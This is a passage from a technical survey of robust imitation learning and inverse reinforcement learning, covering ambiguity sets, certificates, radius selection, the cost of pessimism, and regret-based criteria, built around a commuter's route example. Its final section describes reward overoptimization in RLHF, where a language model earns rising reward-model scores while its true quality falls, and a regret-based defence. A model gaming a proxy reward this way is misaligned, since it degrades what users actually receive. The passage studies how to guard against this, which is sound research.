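The times for the first three methods leave out about 14 hours of initial training, so these methods save time overall only from the third task onwards. That training needs plenty of data, since the robust versions had a clear advantage only with a million recorded transitions. With 100,000, the methods' ranking was inconsistent. A foundation model also generated the expert demonstrations, which may have favoured methods that choose among such a model's policies.

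### A certificate for the controller

Gahlawat and colleagues also deal with a learner that has an imperfect model of its environment. Their low-level controller keeps the distribution of the real system's states within a Wasserstein ball around the planned distribution. The radius of the ball depends on the controller's design and on assumed limits on the disturbances, not on sampling error.

They certify the total imitation gap, which is the largest average distance, at any moment, between the real system and the expert's path in the model. By the triangle inequality, this gap is at most the sum of two others:

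$$\text{total gap}\ \le\ \rho_{\text{policy}}+\rho_{\text{model}}.$$

The first term bounds how far the learned policy deviates from the expert when the model is correct. To keep it small, the learner matches both the expert's actions and the rate at which those actions change with the state. With $n$ demonstrations, this term shrinks like $(\log n)/n$. The second term covers disturbances and model errors, and more demonstrations do not reduce it. The controller predicts the next state, compares it with what happens, and filters the difference to compute a correction.

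The certificate relies on the strong assumptions that the user knows how fast the unmodelled forces and noise can grow with the state, and that nearby paths in the model converge at a known rate under the expert's policy. The combined bound compares the real system only with expert paths from the recorded starting points, not from every start the expert might face.

In a simulation with four state variables and 20 training trajectories, the learned policy worked in the model but became unstable once the disturbances were added. The extra controller kept it stable. For a self-driving car, such a certificate could guarantee that the car stays close to the commuter's route despite wind or worn tyres. The guarantee would also cover mornings when the commuter had missed the turn, so the car would stay close to the mistaken route.

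### Inferring what the demonstrator believes

If the commuter is mistaken, the learner needs to model the commuter's beliefs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) estimates an expert's reward and belief about the dynamics together. The expert's policy depends on both, so the expert's choices carry information about each.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this approach to simulated robots. They model a demonstrator who plans well, with some randomness, for a reward $R$ under believed dynamics $\hat P$. The learner looks for the pair that maximises

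$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\log\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big],$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that follows from $R$ and $\hat P$, and the average runs over the recorded steps. The first part measures how well the pair explains the demonstrator's actions. The second is a prior, an assumption about the demonstrator's knowledge: a larger $\lambda$ means a stronger assumption that their beliefs match what actually happened.

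Suppose the commuter's reward is a fixed amount per minute of driving. The nine-to-one split between A and B implies about −0.22 per minute. The record contains no drives on C, so the prior doesn't constrain the believed time for C, and the learner can attribute the absence of C to a belief that it is slow. This avoids the earlier error of inferring that the commuter enjoys driving. But if the learner also has records of other people driving C in 20 minutes, a high $\lambda$ pushes the believed time towards 20 and the error returns.

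A low $\lambda$ leaves the opposite problem, because beliefs and rewards can substitute for each other. Wei and colleagues prove that for any alternative dynamics $P'$, the reward

$$R'=R-\gamma(P'-\hat P)V$$

leads to exactly the same policy, where $V$ is the value of each state under the original pair. A commuter who believes that C takes 35 minutes behaves just like one who knows it takes 20 but dislikes C as much as 15 extra minutes of driving. A learner with the correct map should take C for the first commuter and A for the second. Behaviour alone cannot tell them apart, so any method has to assume something about what the commuter knows.

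### How confidence in the demonstrator produces caution

The prior also makes the learner cautious, although nobody specifies an ambiguity set. With discounting over long trajectories, Wei and colleagues split the part of the objective that explains the demonstrator's actions into

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tR(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big]+\Delta.$$

The first term is the reward along the demonstrations. The second is the value a planner would expect from the start under the believed dynamics. The last, $\Delta$, measures how much those dynamics exaggerate the value of what follows the demonstrated actions.

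When $\lambda$ is high, the believed dynamics must fit the recorded transitions, so $\Delta$ is close to zero. The learner then improves the fit by raising the reward of the demonstrations and lowering the value of the planner's alternatives. Because the data fix the dynamics along the recorded paths, the estimate can lower that value only by making unrecorded actions lead somewhere bad. The result resembles planning against worst-case dynamics outside the data. If a commuter who knows the roads well never takes C, it is sensible to infer that there is probably something wrong with it, but that inference is wrong if the commuter just hasn't heard about the bypass.

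When $\lambda$ is low, the learner can instead increase $\Delta$ by assuming that the demonstrator's actions lead to better places than they really do. Wei and colleagues observed this on a 5 by 5 grid. With $\lambda=0.001$, the agent's imagined paths included many impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. The inferred reward was also less accurate. They expressed rewards as probabilities that add up to one over the grid, with the true reward entirely on the goal. The inferred reward placed 39% on the goal and its two neighbours when $\lambda=0.001$, but 91% when $\lambda=0.5$ and 89% when $\lambda=10$. A method that estimated the dynamics first and the reward afterwards also placed 39% there.

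To take a worst case over a set, the user chooses the set's centre and radius and gets a certificate. Here $\lambda$ is only a weight, and the learner gets a single estimate of the dynamics and no certificate. Wei and colleagues bound the gap between the learner's and the expert's returns, but the bound depends on the unknown errors in the learned policy and dynamics. The dynamics error has a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, compared with $1/(1-\gamma)$ for the policy error.

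That bound counts any difference between the believed and true dynamics as an error, even when the learner has correctly inferred a false belief. This makes sense because the learner's policy is optimal for the believed dynamics. A learner that discovers the commuter's mistake about C but plans with that same belief will repeat the mistake. To benefit from the bypass, it has to keep the inferred reward and replan with the correct map.

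The main experiments tested caution rather than the handling of false beliefs. Wei and colleagues trained on three simulated robots with three datasets each, using ten expert trajectories and a strong prior. Their methods did best in six of the nine settings and came very close to the best in two more. In the ninth, where the data covered little of the expert's behaviour, a competing method with a different kind of caution did much better, and they suggest that their own approach was too conservative there. They leave the choice of a prior for biased human demonstrators to future work. That choice is difficult because a high $\lambda$ protects a learner with little data through the assumption that the demonstrator knows the environment well, which is false for the mistaken commuter.

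## What the guarantee says and how the radius is chosen

The same short argument supports the guarantees for moment sets and Wasserstein balls:

1. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the ambiguity set contains the true distribution.
2. The learner picks the answer with the smallest worst-case loss over the set, and that loss is the certificate.
3. So with probability at least $1-\beta$, the true expected loss is no larger than the certificate.

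The conclusion follows because the true distribution, if it is in the set, is one of the candidates for the worst case. This holds for every answer the learner could give, including one chosen after seeing the data. Choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case loss makes the certificate as low as possible, but the certificate is valid without it.

The probability is over the random draw of the record. If we drew many records of the same commuter and computed a certificate from each with $\beta=0.05$, we would expect at least 95% of the certificates to be valid, but we could not tell from a single record whether its certificate was valid. Even a valid certificate bounds only the average loss, not the loss on a particular morning.

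Theorem 2 of Chen and colleagues applies this argument to imitation. If the set contains the demonstrator's true policy with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the true imitation loss exceeds the value of the training game with probability at most $\alpha$. The theorem assumes this coverage but gives no way to achieve it. Proposition 4.4 of Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues gives a radius at which a Wasserstein ball contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-\beta$, assuming that the recorded pairs are independent and that extreme values are very rare. The radius also includes a fixed allowance for noise in the record. Derman and Mannor (2020), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for uncertain dynamics, where the worst-case return is a lower bound on the average return.

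The second step requires the algorithm to find the worst case. If the adversary's search stops early, it may miss a worse demonstrator, which would make the computed loss too low. A learner that stops once no reply can raise the loss by more than 0.01 should add 0.01 to its certificate.

### Why an exact match rarely contains the demonstrator

Suppose the commuter takes road A on 90% of mornings in the long run and road B on the rest, for an average of 31 minutes. The average over a 20-day record is exactly 31 minutes only 29% of the time. Otherwise, a moment set with no tolerance excludes the real commuter. Over 200 days, the recorded average is usually closer to 31 minutes, but the chance of an exact match falls to 9% because the average can take many more values. With continuous features, the chance of an exact match is typically zero, in which case Theorem 2 gives no guarantee.

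The set therefore needs a tolerance. For $N$ independent values between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that their average is off by $t$ or more to $2e^{-2Nt^2}$. With $K$ features, the chance that at least one average is off by that much is at most $K$ times as large, a step known as the union bound. Setting the total equal to $\beta$ gives

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

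For a one-step decision with ten features, 100 demonstrations and 95% confidence, this is $\sqrt{\log(400)/200}\approx0.17$, so each average may be off by up to 17% of the feature's full range. Halving the tolerance takes four times as many demonstrations, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 30,000. The number of features matters much less. With 1,000 features, the tolerance rises only to 0.23.

The commuter's travel time has a range of ten minutes, so its tolerance is ten times the value from the formula. The table assumes that the recorded average is 31 minutes and that the learner loses one point for each wrong prediction.

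| Mornings recorded | Tolerance (minutes) | Longest average drive in the set (minutes) | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.0 | 34.0 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 32.0 | 0.39 |
| 2,000 | 0.3 | 31.3 | 0.26 |

With no tolerance, the learner would report 0.20 in every row, but without the 95% guarantee. A learner with no record could guarantee 0.67 by choosing one of the three roads at random, and the certificate for 20 mornings is only slightly better than that.

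### A tolerance is a penalty on the reward weights

The tolerance changes the training problem in a simple way. Let the adversary choose an offset $\delta_k$ between $-t$ and $t$ for each feature, and require its average features to equal $\tilde c+\delta$ instead of $\tilde c$. In the Lagrangian form of the game, the term $-w\cdot\tilde c$ becomes $-w\cdot\tilde c-w\cdot\delta$. The adversary gains most by setting each offset to $t$ with the opposite sign to its weight, which adds $t|w_k|$ per feature:

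$$\min_w\Big\{\min_{\hat\pi}\max_{\check\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\mathrm{loss}(\hat S_t,\check S_t)+w\cdot\phi(\check S_t)\Big]-w\cdot\tilde c+t\sum_k|w_k|\Big\}.$$

The $t$ in front of the last sum is the tolerance, not the time step. In the 200-morning example, the weight is −0.2 per minute and the tolerance is 0.96 minutes, so the penalty is 0.19, which raises the certificate from 0.20 to 0.39.

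A user can set the strength of this penalty from Hoeffding's inequality before training. With the squared penalty that Bashiri and colleagues add to their game, the averages can deviate by $\lambda$ times the final weights, so the user finds out the tolerance only after training.

### Why Wasserstein balls need more data

A moment set only has to get a few averages right, whereas a Wasserstein ball has to contain the whole distribution. Once $N$ is large enough, the part of the radius that covers sampling error in Proposition 4.4 is

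$$\varepsilon_N(\beta)=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2N}\right)^{\min(p/d,\,1/2)},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates in the signal and decision together, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants that depend on $d$ and on how rare extreme values are. The radius shrinks like $N^{-\min(p/d,1/2)}$. With $p=1$ and $d=10$, halving it takes $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as much data. The largest experiment in the same paper had 50 signal and 50 decision variables, for which the factor is about $10^{30}$.

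The rate comes from *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013), which also gives an example where it cannot be improved. Suppose $N$ data points are drawn uniformly from a $d$-dimensional cube, which we divide into about $N$ smaller cubes with sides proportional to $N^{-1/d}$. With a probability that does not fall as $N$ grows, about half of the smaller cubes contain no data point. The probability mass in these empty cubes must move a distance of order $N^{-1/d}$ to reach a data point, so the Wasserstein distance is at least of that order.

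This result also shows that the formula in Proposition 4.4 overstates how quickly a 2-Wasserstein radius can shrink with more data. The exponent $p/d$ in Fournier and Guillin's theorem applies to the distance raised to the power $p$, so the distance shrinks only like $N^{-1/d}$ in high dimensions. In ten dimensions, the formula implies that halving the radius takes 32 times as much data, but the correct factor is 1,024. The two rates agree when $p=1$.

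The dimension problem doesn't arise for the commuter's record, because there are only three possible outcomes. If the roads are one unit apart, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound give a 95% radius of 0.35 for 20 mornings and 0.11 for 200. The radius of 0.05 in the earlier examples would require about 960 mornings, or nearly four years of working days.

For continuous data, the unknown constants make it hard to compute a radius from Proposition 4.4. Even an explicit radius may be too large to be useful. *Distributionally Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Stochastic LTI Systems* (2026) derives one for controllers but warns that it "may be overly conservative in practice".

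### Long trajectories

When each demonstration is a whole trajectory, the dimension grows with the number of steps. The basketball sequences in Chen and colleagues' camera study averaged 376 frames. With one camera angle per frame, an average sequence has 376 coordinates, so halving the radius of a 1-Wasserstein ball could take about $10^{113}$ times as many sequences. Their moment set avoids this problem because it depends on only 33 averages.

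Uncertain dynamics can cause the same problem. In Derman and Mannor's theorem, the dimension is the number of states times the number of actions, which is 324 for a 9 by 9 grid with four actions. With too little data, their ball contains every distribution on the permitted dynamics, so the estimate at its centre does not affect the plan.

The problem is milder for moment sets, where the tolerance for a feature's total over a trajectory grows in proportion to the number of steps, so 0.17 for one step becomes 2.8 for sixteen. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) proves that errors of this kind can make a learner that matches the recorded averages fall short of the expert by an amount proportional to $T/\sqrt N$ for $T$ steps and $N$ demonstrations, even with two states and two actions. For a fixed number of steps, the gap for an algorithm called Mimic-MD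 shrinks like $1/N$, so matching noisy averages can require more demonstrations than necessary.

### Valid bounds without coverage

The certificate is valid if the ball contains the true distribution, but this isn't necessary. The true distribution can lie outside the ball as long as the learner's answer has no more loss under it than under the worst distribution inside. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) explains that the dependence on dimension is unavoidable if the ball must contain the true distribution, but that smaller balls often give valid bounds.

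Several later results use this freedom. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) gives guarantees that avoid the dimension problem for general loss functions. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) reviews work showing that a radius of order $1/\sqrt N$ is enough in structured settings such as linear models.

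Quantile regression shows how this can work. The method predicts, for example, a travel time that the commuter will exceed on only one morning in ten. Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, start from the fact that the loss in quantile regression depends on each data point only through the prediction error, $Y-\beta\cdot X$, where $\beta$ now stands for the regression weights. For any fixed weights, the worst case over a ball in many dimensions therefore reduces to the worst case over a ball in one dimension. A radius of order $1/\sqrt N$, times a slowly growing factor, is then enough.

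The suboptimality loss from inverse optimisation has a related structure. When costs are linear, it depends only on the cost of the recorded decision and the lowest available cost. But the lowest cost is not linear in the signal, so the quantile regression result does not carry over directly. Gao's approach is more promising because it covers general losses, but a user would have to check that its conditions hold for their problem.

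With a smaller ball, the user can no longer say that the real demonstrator is among those the learner planned for, and the guarantee applies only to the losses that the theorem covers. A ball that contains the true distribution gives a valid bound for any loss.

### Choosing the radius by cross-validation

In practice, users often choose the radius by testing several values. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues divide the data into five parts and try eight radii from 0.0001 to 0.5. For each part, they train on the other four with every radius and record which radius gives the best predictions on the held-out part. They average the five recorded radii, train again on all the data with the average, and report the resulting worst-case loss as the certificate.

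This procedure selects the radius for predictive accuracy, without using the confidence level $1-\beta$. If a tiny radius predicts best, the reported certificate is little more than the training loss, which tends to understate the loss on new data. With ten recorded pairs, each held-out part contains only two, so the choice of radius is also noisy.

In the largest experiment, none of the eight radii could have provided coverage. With only ten recorded signals, each with 50 components, a new signal is nearly always more than 5 units from all of them. The true distribution is therefore typically more than 5 units from the centre of the ball, while the largest radius tested was 0.5. The robust method still reduced the suboptimality loss, so the improvement must have come from regularisation rather than coverage.

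In simulations, researchers can measure how much the radii suited to the two aims differ. Zhang and colleagues do this for quantile regression. For each sample size, they record the radius chosen by cross-validation, the radius with the lowest test loss, and the smallest radius whose certificate is valid in at least 95% of trials.

A user who wants both good predictions and a valid bound can set aside some demonstrations and test the finished learner on them once. If always predicting road A is wrong on 10% of 200 fresh mornings, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error rate below 19% with 95% confidence, whereas the moment set's certificate for 200 mornings was 39%. The separate test is the better source of a guarantee when data is plentiful. It is less attractive with only 20 mornings, because each morning used for testing can't be used for training.

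### When one person supplies every demonstration

All these calculations assume independent demonstrations. Consecutive video frames are far from independent, because the camera angle hardly changes in a sixtieth of a second. The camera study had 23 training sequences with about 8,600 frames in total. If the sequences are independent, the 95% tolerance for 33 features is about 40% of each feature's range. Counting every frame as a separate demonstration would give 2%, which is far too small.

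Results for dependent data are weaker. Fournier and Guillin extend their bounds on the average Wasserstein distance to some dependent sequences, including Markov chains, but leave the corresponding high-probability bounds to future work. *Convergence rate of the occupation measure of classes of ergodic processes* (2026) bounds the average distance for a single process observed continuously over time. Markov's inequality turns any such bound into a 95% guarantee, but the radius must then be 20 times the bound on the average.

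A single demonstrator causes a different problem if the learner is meant to serve other people. Suppose commuters' long-run average travel times vary with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, and each commuter's mornings vary by another 3 minutes around their own average. With $n$ mornings from each of $M$ people, the standard error of the overall average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2}{M}+\frac{3^2}{Mn}}.$$

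For 200 mornings from one person, it is 3.0 minutes, and recording that person for longer barely reduces it. With ten mornings from each of 20 people, it falls to 0.7 minutes. Data from one person can describe that commuter accurately but provide little information about commuters in general.

All the basketball recordings, including those used for testing, came from one human operator. The results therefore show how well the learner imitates that person's camera work, and a certificate from the same recordings would not apply to other operators.

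### The bounded loss

The certificates limit a learner's average loss in predicting or imitating behaviour. They do not limit the error in the learned reward.

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues define a separate measure for that error, the squared difference between the true and learned costs. They point out that the learner cannot calculate it because it never observes the true costs.

Bounding the reward requires other information. Kim and colleagues use several imperfect demonstrators and assume a stated limit on how far each one falls short of the optimum. They keep only the rewards that satisfy every limit, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it. Their guarantees apply to that set rather than to predictions of behaviour.

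In the toll example, a learner that estimates the value of the commuter's time at 41 cents a minute instead of a dollar still has zero prediction loss until the tolls or travel times change.

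## How much performance the pessimism costs

A learner that plans for the worst-case demonstrator may do worse with the demonstrator it actually meets. The usual name for this cost is conservatism. Let $x_\varepsilon$ be the robust answer at radius $\varepsilon$, $x_0$ the answer that simply fits the record, and $P$ the true distribution. The cost is then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x_\varepsilon,Z)]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x_0,Z)],$$

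which a user can estimate on fresh demonstrations. A loose certificate doesn't necessarily mean a high cost, because the learner may give the same answer with or without the ambiguity set. The cost can also be negative, in which case the pessimism has improved ordinary performance.

### From copying the record to ignoring it

At radius zero, the set contains only the record. A learner that loses a point for each wrong prediction then predicts road A every morning, while a learner with log loss assigns each road a probability equal to its frequency in the record.

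The learner now plans for the worst commuter in a Wasserstein ball around the record, with all roads one unit apart and one point lost per mistake. It keeps predicting A until the radius reaches 0.57, when the ball first includes a commuter who takes each road a third of the time. Any prediction about that commuter is wrong two thirds of the time. From that radius up, the learner can do no better than pick a road at random, and the demonstrations no longer affect its choice. If the real commuter behaves as recorded, the learner's true loss rises from 0.10 to 0.67.

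The learner therefore loses no performance at 0.35, the 95% radius for a 20-day record, although the certificate there is 0.45. It does worse with the moment set for the same 20 mornings. That set's three-minute tolerance allows so many trips on C that the learner predicts A only two thirds of the time and C the rest. The learner's true loss is 0.40, because the commuter never takes C.

*On Data-Driven Robust Optimization With Multiple Uncertainty Subsets* (2025) notes that optimizing over a large enough KL set also reduces to planning for the worst outcome. A KL ball around the commuter's record contains no distribution that includes trips on C, so beyond a radius of 0.51 the learner splits its predictions evenly between A and B.

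### Why a little pessimism can help

Suppose the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between outcomes. This $L$ is the loss's Lipschitz constant. For any distribution $Q$ in a 1-Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$, let $\gamma$ be the cheapest plan for moving the record $\hat P$ to $Q$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell(\hat Z)]=\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\ell(Z)-\ell(\hat Z)]\le L\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[d(Z,\hat Z)]=L\,W_1(Q,\hat P)\le L\varepsilon.$$

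The worst-case loss is therefore at most the sample loss plus $\varepsilon L$, as part of Proposition 1 in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) states. This bound can be loose when the possible outcomes are limited. For the learner that always predicts A, the bound at radius 1 is 1.1, although the loss cannot exceed 1. According to *Nash Equilibria, Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023), the bound is exact if the loss is convex and outcomes can lie anywhere in the space.

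The term $\varepsilon L$ acts as a regularisation penalty. Suppose a learner predicts that each millimetre of rain adds $\beta$ minutes to the drive, and its loss is the absolute error. If the adversary can change only the recorded rainfall, then $L=|\beta|$. The robust learner minimises the average error plus $\varepsilon|\beta|$, which pulls the estimate of $\beta$ towards zero. The lasso, a standard regression method, uses the same penalty.

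Shrinking estimates of $\beta$ toward zero can improve predictions when data are scarce. Suppose the true $\beta$ is 1 and a short record gives unbiased estimates with a standard error of 1, so the mean squared error is 1. Halving every estimate adds a bias of 0.5 but also halves the standard error, so the mean squared error falls to 0.5. With a long record and a standard error of 0.1, halving the estimates raises the mean squared error from 0.01 to about 0.25. A radius that helps with ten demonstrations may therefore hurt with a thousand.

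Sometimes the penalty doesn't change the best decision. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* shows that if $L$ is the same for every decision and outcomes are unbounded, the robust learner and the ordinary one have the same best decisions at every radius. For example, a learner that predicts a single travel time and loses a point per minute of error predicts 30 minutes, the median of the commuter's record, however large the ball. But if travel times must lie between 30 and 40 minutes, a very large ball moves the prediction to 35.

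Derman and Mannor prove a similar bound for reinforcement learning. They estimate the dynamics separately from each of $n$ recorded episodes and put a Wasserstein ball of radius $\alpha$ around the distribution of these estimates. A policy's worst-case return is then at least

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n v_i-\alpha\,\frac{\beta\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $v_i$ is its return under the dynamics from episode $i$, $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and $\beta$ is now a constant in the bound. A planner can compute this without solving a robust problem. But the penalty is the same for every policy, so it lowers the guarantee without changing which policy looks best. (The theorem also allows a smaller penalty that varies with the policy, which could change the choice.) The penalty is also large. With $\gamma=0.9$ and both constants equal to 1, it is 90 per unit of radius, while returns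 lie between −10 and 10.

A recent experiment suggests that robustness can improve ordinary performance. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization*, Dimanidis, Ok and Mohajerin Esfahani (2025) trained a controller for a simulated quadrotor from recorded flights. A planner first worked out in hindsight what the quadrotor should have done, allowing the disturbances to differ from the recorded ones by up to a chosen radius. The controller then learned to imitate the planner by minimising the suboptimality loss. Raising the radius up to a certain value improved flight performance, even without a systematic shift in the disturbances. The tuned controller also beat a planner that knew every future disturbance but relied on a simplified linear model. Dimanidis and colleagues think robustness helped to make up for the errors in that model. The experiment dealt with uncertainty about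 disturbances rather than demonstrators, and the result depends on tuning the radius to the task.

### An implausible opponent

Critics of the worst-case approach object that it plans for an implausible demonstrator. It treats all members of the ambiguity set equally, however unlikely they are, and the more closely the learner guards against the worst one, the less it uses the evidence about the others. Rectangular sets make this worse by letting every estimate take its worst value at once.

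Brown and colleagues object that methods that plan for the worst reward function can be too cautious. Their example is a robot that refuses to cross an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it might be lava. They argue that even in risky settings, ignoring average performance can lead to absurd caution, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

In Snow and Krishnamurthy's 2024 radar test, caution nearly halved the worst-case error but raised the average error by about 10%. *Distributionally Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Process with Moment-based Ambiguity* (Nakao, Jiang and Shen, 2019) measured the performance lost to caution in a simulated flu season. A health authority sees the rate of flu-like illness but not whether there is an epidemic. Each period it chooses among three levels of restrictions or pays for closer inspection. It is unsure of the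 probabilities that describe how its actions affect the epidemic, and a moment set limits how far they stray from their estimates on average. Nakao and colleagues compared three policies over 5,000 simulations in each setting.

| Policy | Median reward, estimates correct | Median reward, worst distribution | 5th percentile, estimates correct | 5th percentile, worst distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
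| Trusts the estimates | −541 | −610 | −657 | −696 |
| Distributionally robust | −559 | −590 | −669 | −678 |
| Plans for the worst single case | −570 | −586 | −689 | −692 |

At the median, the distributionally robust policy gives up 18 points when the estimates are correct and gains 20 under the worst distribution. An authority that cares about typical results should therefore want it only if bad conditions are about as likely as the expected ones. The tradeoff is better for an authority that cares about bad seasons, because at the 5th percentile the policy gives up 12 points and gains 18. Planning for the worst single case gives up another 11 points at the median and gains only 4 more.

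Nakao and colleagues also tested what happens when the set has the wrong size. They trained policies with sizes of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09, and let the adversary use sizes from 0 to 0.09. The rewards hardly changed. One likely reason is that the authority has only four actions, and a larger set mainly makes it switch to inspection a little sooner. Like the commuter's learner, it often makes the same choice at very different sizes. Only one state-action pair was uncertain in this test, so the result may not carry over to problems where many estimates can be wrong at once.

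### Smaller sets from a Bayesian posterior

One reply to the objection is to keep planning for the worst case, but over a smaller set. Russel and Petrik (2018), in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, do this for uncertain dynamics. They use the data to update a prior over the dynamics, then find, for each state and action, the smallest ball around the average that contains the true probabilities with high posterior probability. This ball is usually smaller than one based on Hoeffding's inequality, because that inequality has to hold for every possible distribution.

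RSVF shrinks the set further by giving up coverage. The set only has to be pessimistic enough about the value of the states that may come next. Those values depend on the policy, which depends on the set, so RSVF starts with a guess at the values, builds a set that is safe for them and solves for a new policy. If the set isn't safe for the new policy's values, RSVF adds them to the values the set must be safe for, then rebuilds the set and solves again.

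Suppose the commuter's 20-day record has 18 trips on A and two on B, and every combination of long-run shares was equally likely beforehand. Then the posterior probability is 95% that always predicting A has an error rate below 0.32. The robust certificates were higher, at 0.45 for the Wasserstein ball and 0.60 for the moment set.

In a simulation of controlling an invasive species, the gap between the guaranteed return and the true optimum was almost twice as large with plain Bayesian sets as with RSVF. Yet none of RSVF's guarantees failed, although a 95% method may fail one time in twenty. Russel and Petrik conclude that even these sets are too cautious, and attribute this to the union bound across states, approximations in building the sets, and rectangularity. RSVF's advantage also depends on the prior, and a misleading prior could produce a small set in the wrong place.

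### Averaging over the bad cases

Brown and colleagues keep the posterior but replace the single worst case with an average over bad ones. Their method is called Bayesian robust optimisation for imitation learning (BROIL), and its uncertainty is over the reward function rather than the demonstrator's behaviour. It samples many rewards $R$ from the posterior, then finds the policy that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)].$$

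Here $\psi$ is the policy's return, and CVaR is its average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the sampled rewards. The user chooses $\lambda$ between 1, which optimizes only average performance, and 0, which optimizes only CVaR. The problem is a linear program over occupancy measures.

CVaR is itself a worst case, but with a limit on how much the adversary can raise the weight of any one reward. With 2,000 sampled rewards and $\alpha=5\%$, the adversary has to spread its weight over at least 100 of them, whereas a full worst case would let it put all the weight on one.

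The first experiment concerned a factory machine that passes through four stages of wear, and used a prior over costs with no demonstrations. Replacing parts is expensive, while doing nothing is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive, especially for an old machine. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 reward functions and set $\alpha$ to 1%. The policy optimized for average performance never replaced any parts. The most cautious policy sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages and always did so in the fourth. Policies between these two gave up a little average return and did much better in the worst 1% of cases.

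The second experiment used a small grid with white and red cells and a single demonstration that stayed on white. The demonstration suggests that red is worse but doesn't show by how much, so it is unclear whether a shortcut through red is worthwhile. Brown and colleagues again sampled 2,000 rewards, this time with $\alpha=5\%$. The policy optimized for average performance took the shortcut. An older method that plans for the worst reward always avoided red, but it also tried to match the demonstrated feature counts exactly, which made it wander and sometimes finish late. Maximum-entropy IRL also wandered, and sometimes crossed red cells.

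BROIL outperformed both other methods on average and in the worst 5% of cases, partly because every policy was scored under the posterior that BROIL optimises. That posterior also depends on the assumption that the demonstrator makes mistakes at random, and makes them less often when they would lose more reward.

Solving the linear program for a grid with 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop. This time excludes sampling the posterior, which requires solving a planning problem for each proposed reward and may be much slower in complex tasks.

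### Measuring regret instead of loss

A learner that considers only absolute loss can direct its caution at cases where every option would go badly. Suppose road A takes 30 minutes on a normal day and 60 in a storm, while road C takes 35 and 59. Planning for the longest drive favours C, which is one minute faster in a storm but five minutes slower on every normal day.

Regret compares each choice with the best one available in the same conditions. The regret is at most one minute for A and up to five for C, so a learner that minimises worst-case regret chooses A. Minimising regret isn't always the better criterion, since a passenger who will miss a flight if the drive takes 60 minutes should prefer C.

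In Brown and colleagues' grid experiment, BROIL's most cautious policy crossed one red cell when it was based on absolute return, but avoided red entirely when return was measured relative to the demonstrator. The demonstrator had never entered red, so entering it risked doing worse than the demonstrator.

*PAGAR* (2023) trains an imitation learner to minimise its largest regret across a set of candidate rewards. The regret for each reward is the gap in performance between the learner and the best policy for that reward. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which the resulting policy performs acceptably for every reward in the set that fits the intended task. One condition is that some policy can imitate the expert closely enough.

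The most direct comparison of the two criteria comes from Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They study language models trained to earn high scores from a reward model, itself trained on human preferences. After enough training, the scores keep rising while the responses get worse. To guard against this, they let the adversary change the scores $\hat r_i$ of the possible responses by up to $\delta$ in total. If the model gives response $i$ probability $\pi_i$, the two criteria are

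$$\max_\pi\ \pi\cdot\hat r-\delta\max_i\pi_i\quad\text{(value)},\qquad \max_\pi\ \pi\cdot\hat r-\max_i(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)\quad\text{(regret)}.$$

The value criterion penalises concentration on any response, good or bad, while the regret criterion mainly protects against neglecting a response that scores nearly as well as the best. Both choose the top-scoring response when $\delta$ is near zero and approach a uniform choice when $\delta$ is very large.

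The value and regret criteria can differ greatly in between. Suppose a learner estimates that road A saves the commuter 10 minutes, C saves 5 and B saves none, and $\delta$ is 6. The value criterion splits its choices equally between A and C, while the regret criterion takes A 92% of the time and C 8%. If the estimates are right, the value criterion gives up an average of 2.5 minutes a day and the regret criterion about 0.4. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret criterion never does worse than the value criterion if the reward model ranks every response correctly, but their theorem doesn't cover models that make ranking errors.

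The experiment used a language model with half a billion parameters and took a separate, stronger reward model as the measure of true quality. The table shows each method's best improvement during training, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Best improvement in true quality |
|---|---|
| GRPO, a standard method without robustness | 1.27 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |
| Worst-case regret, simple version | 1.17 |
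| Worst-case regret, refined version | 1.43 |

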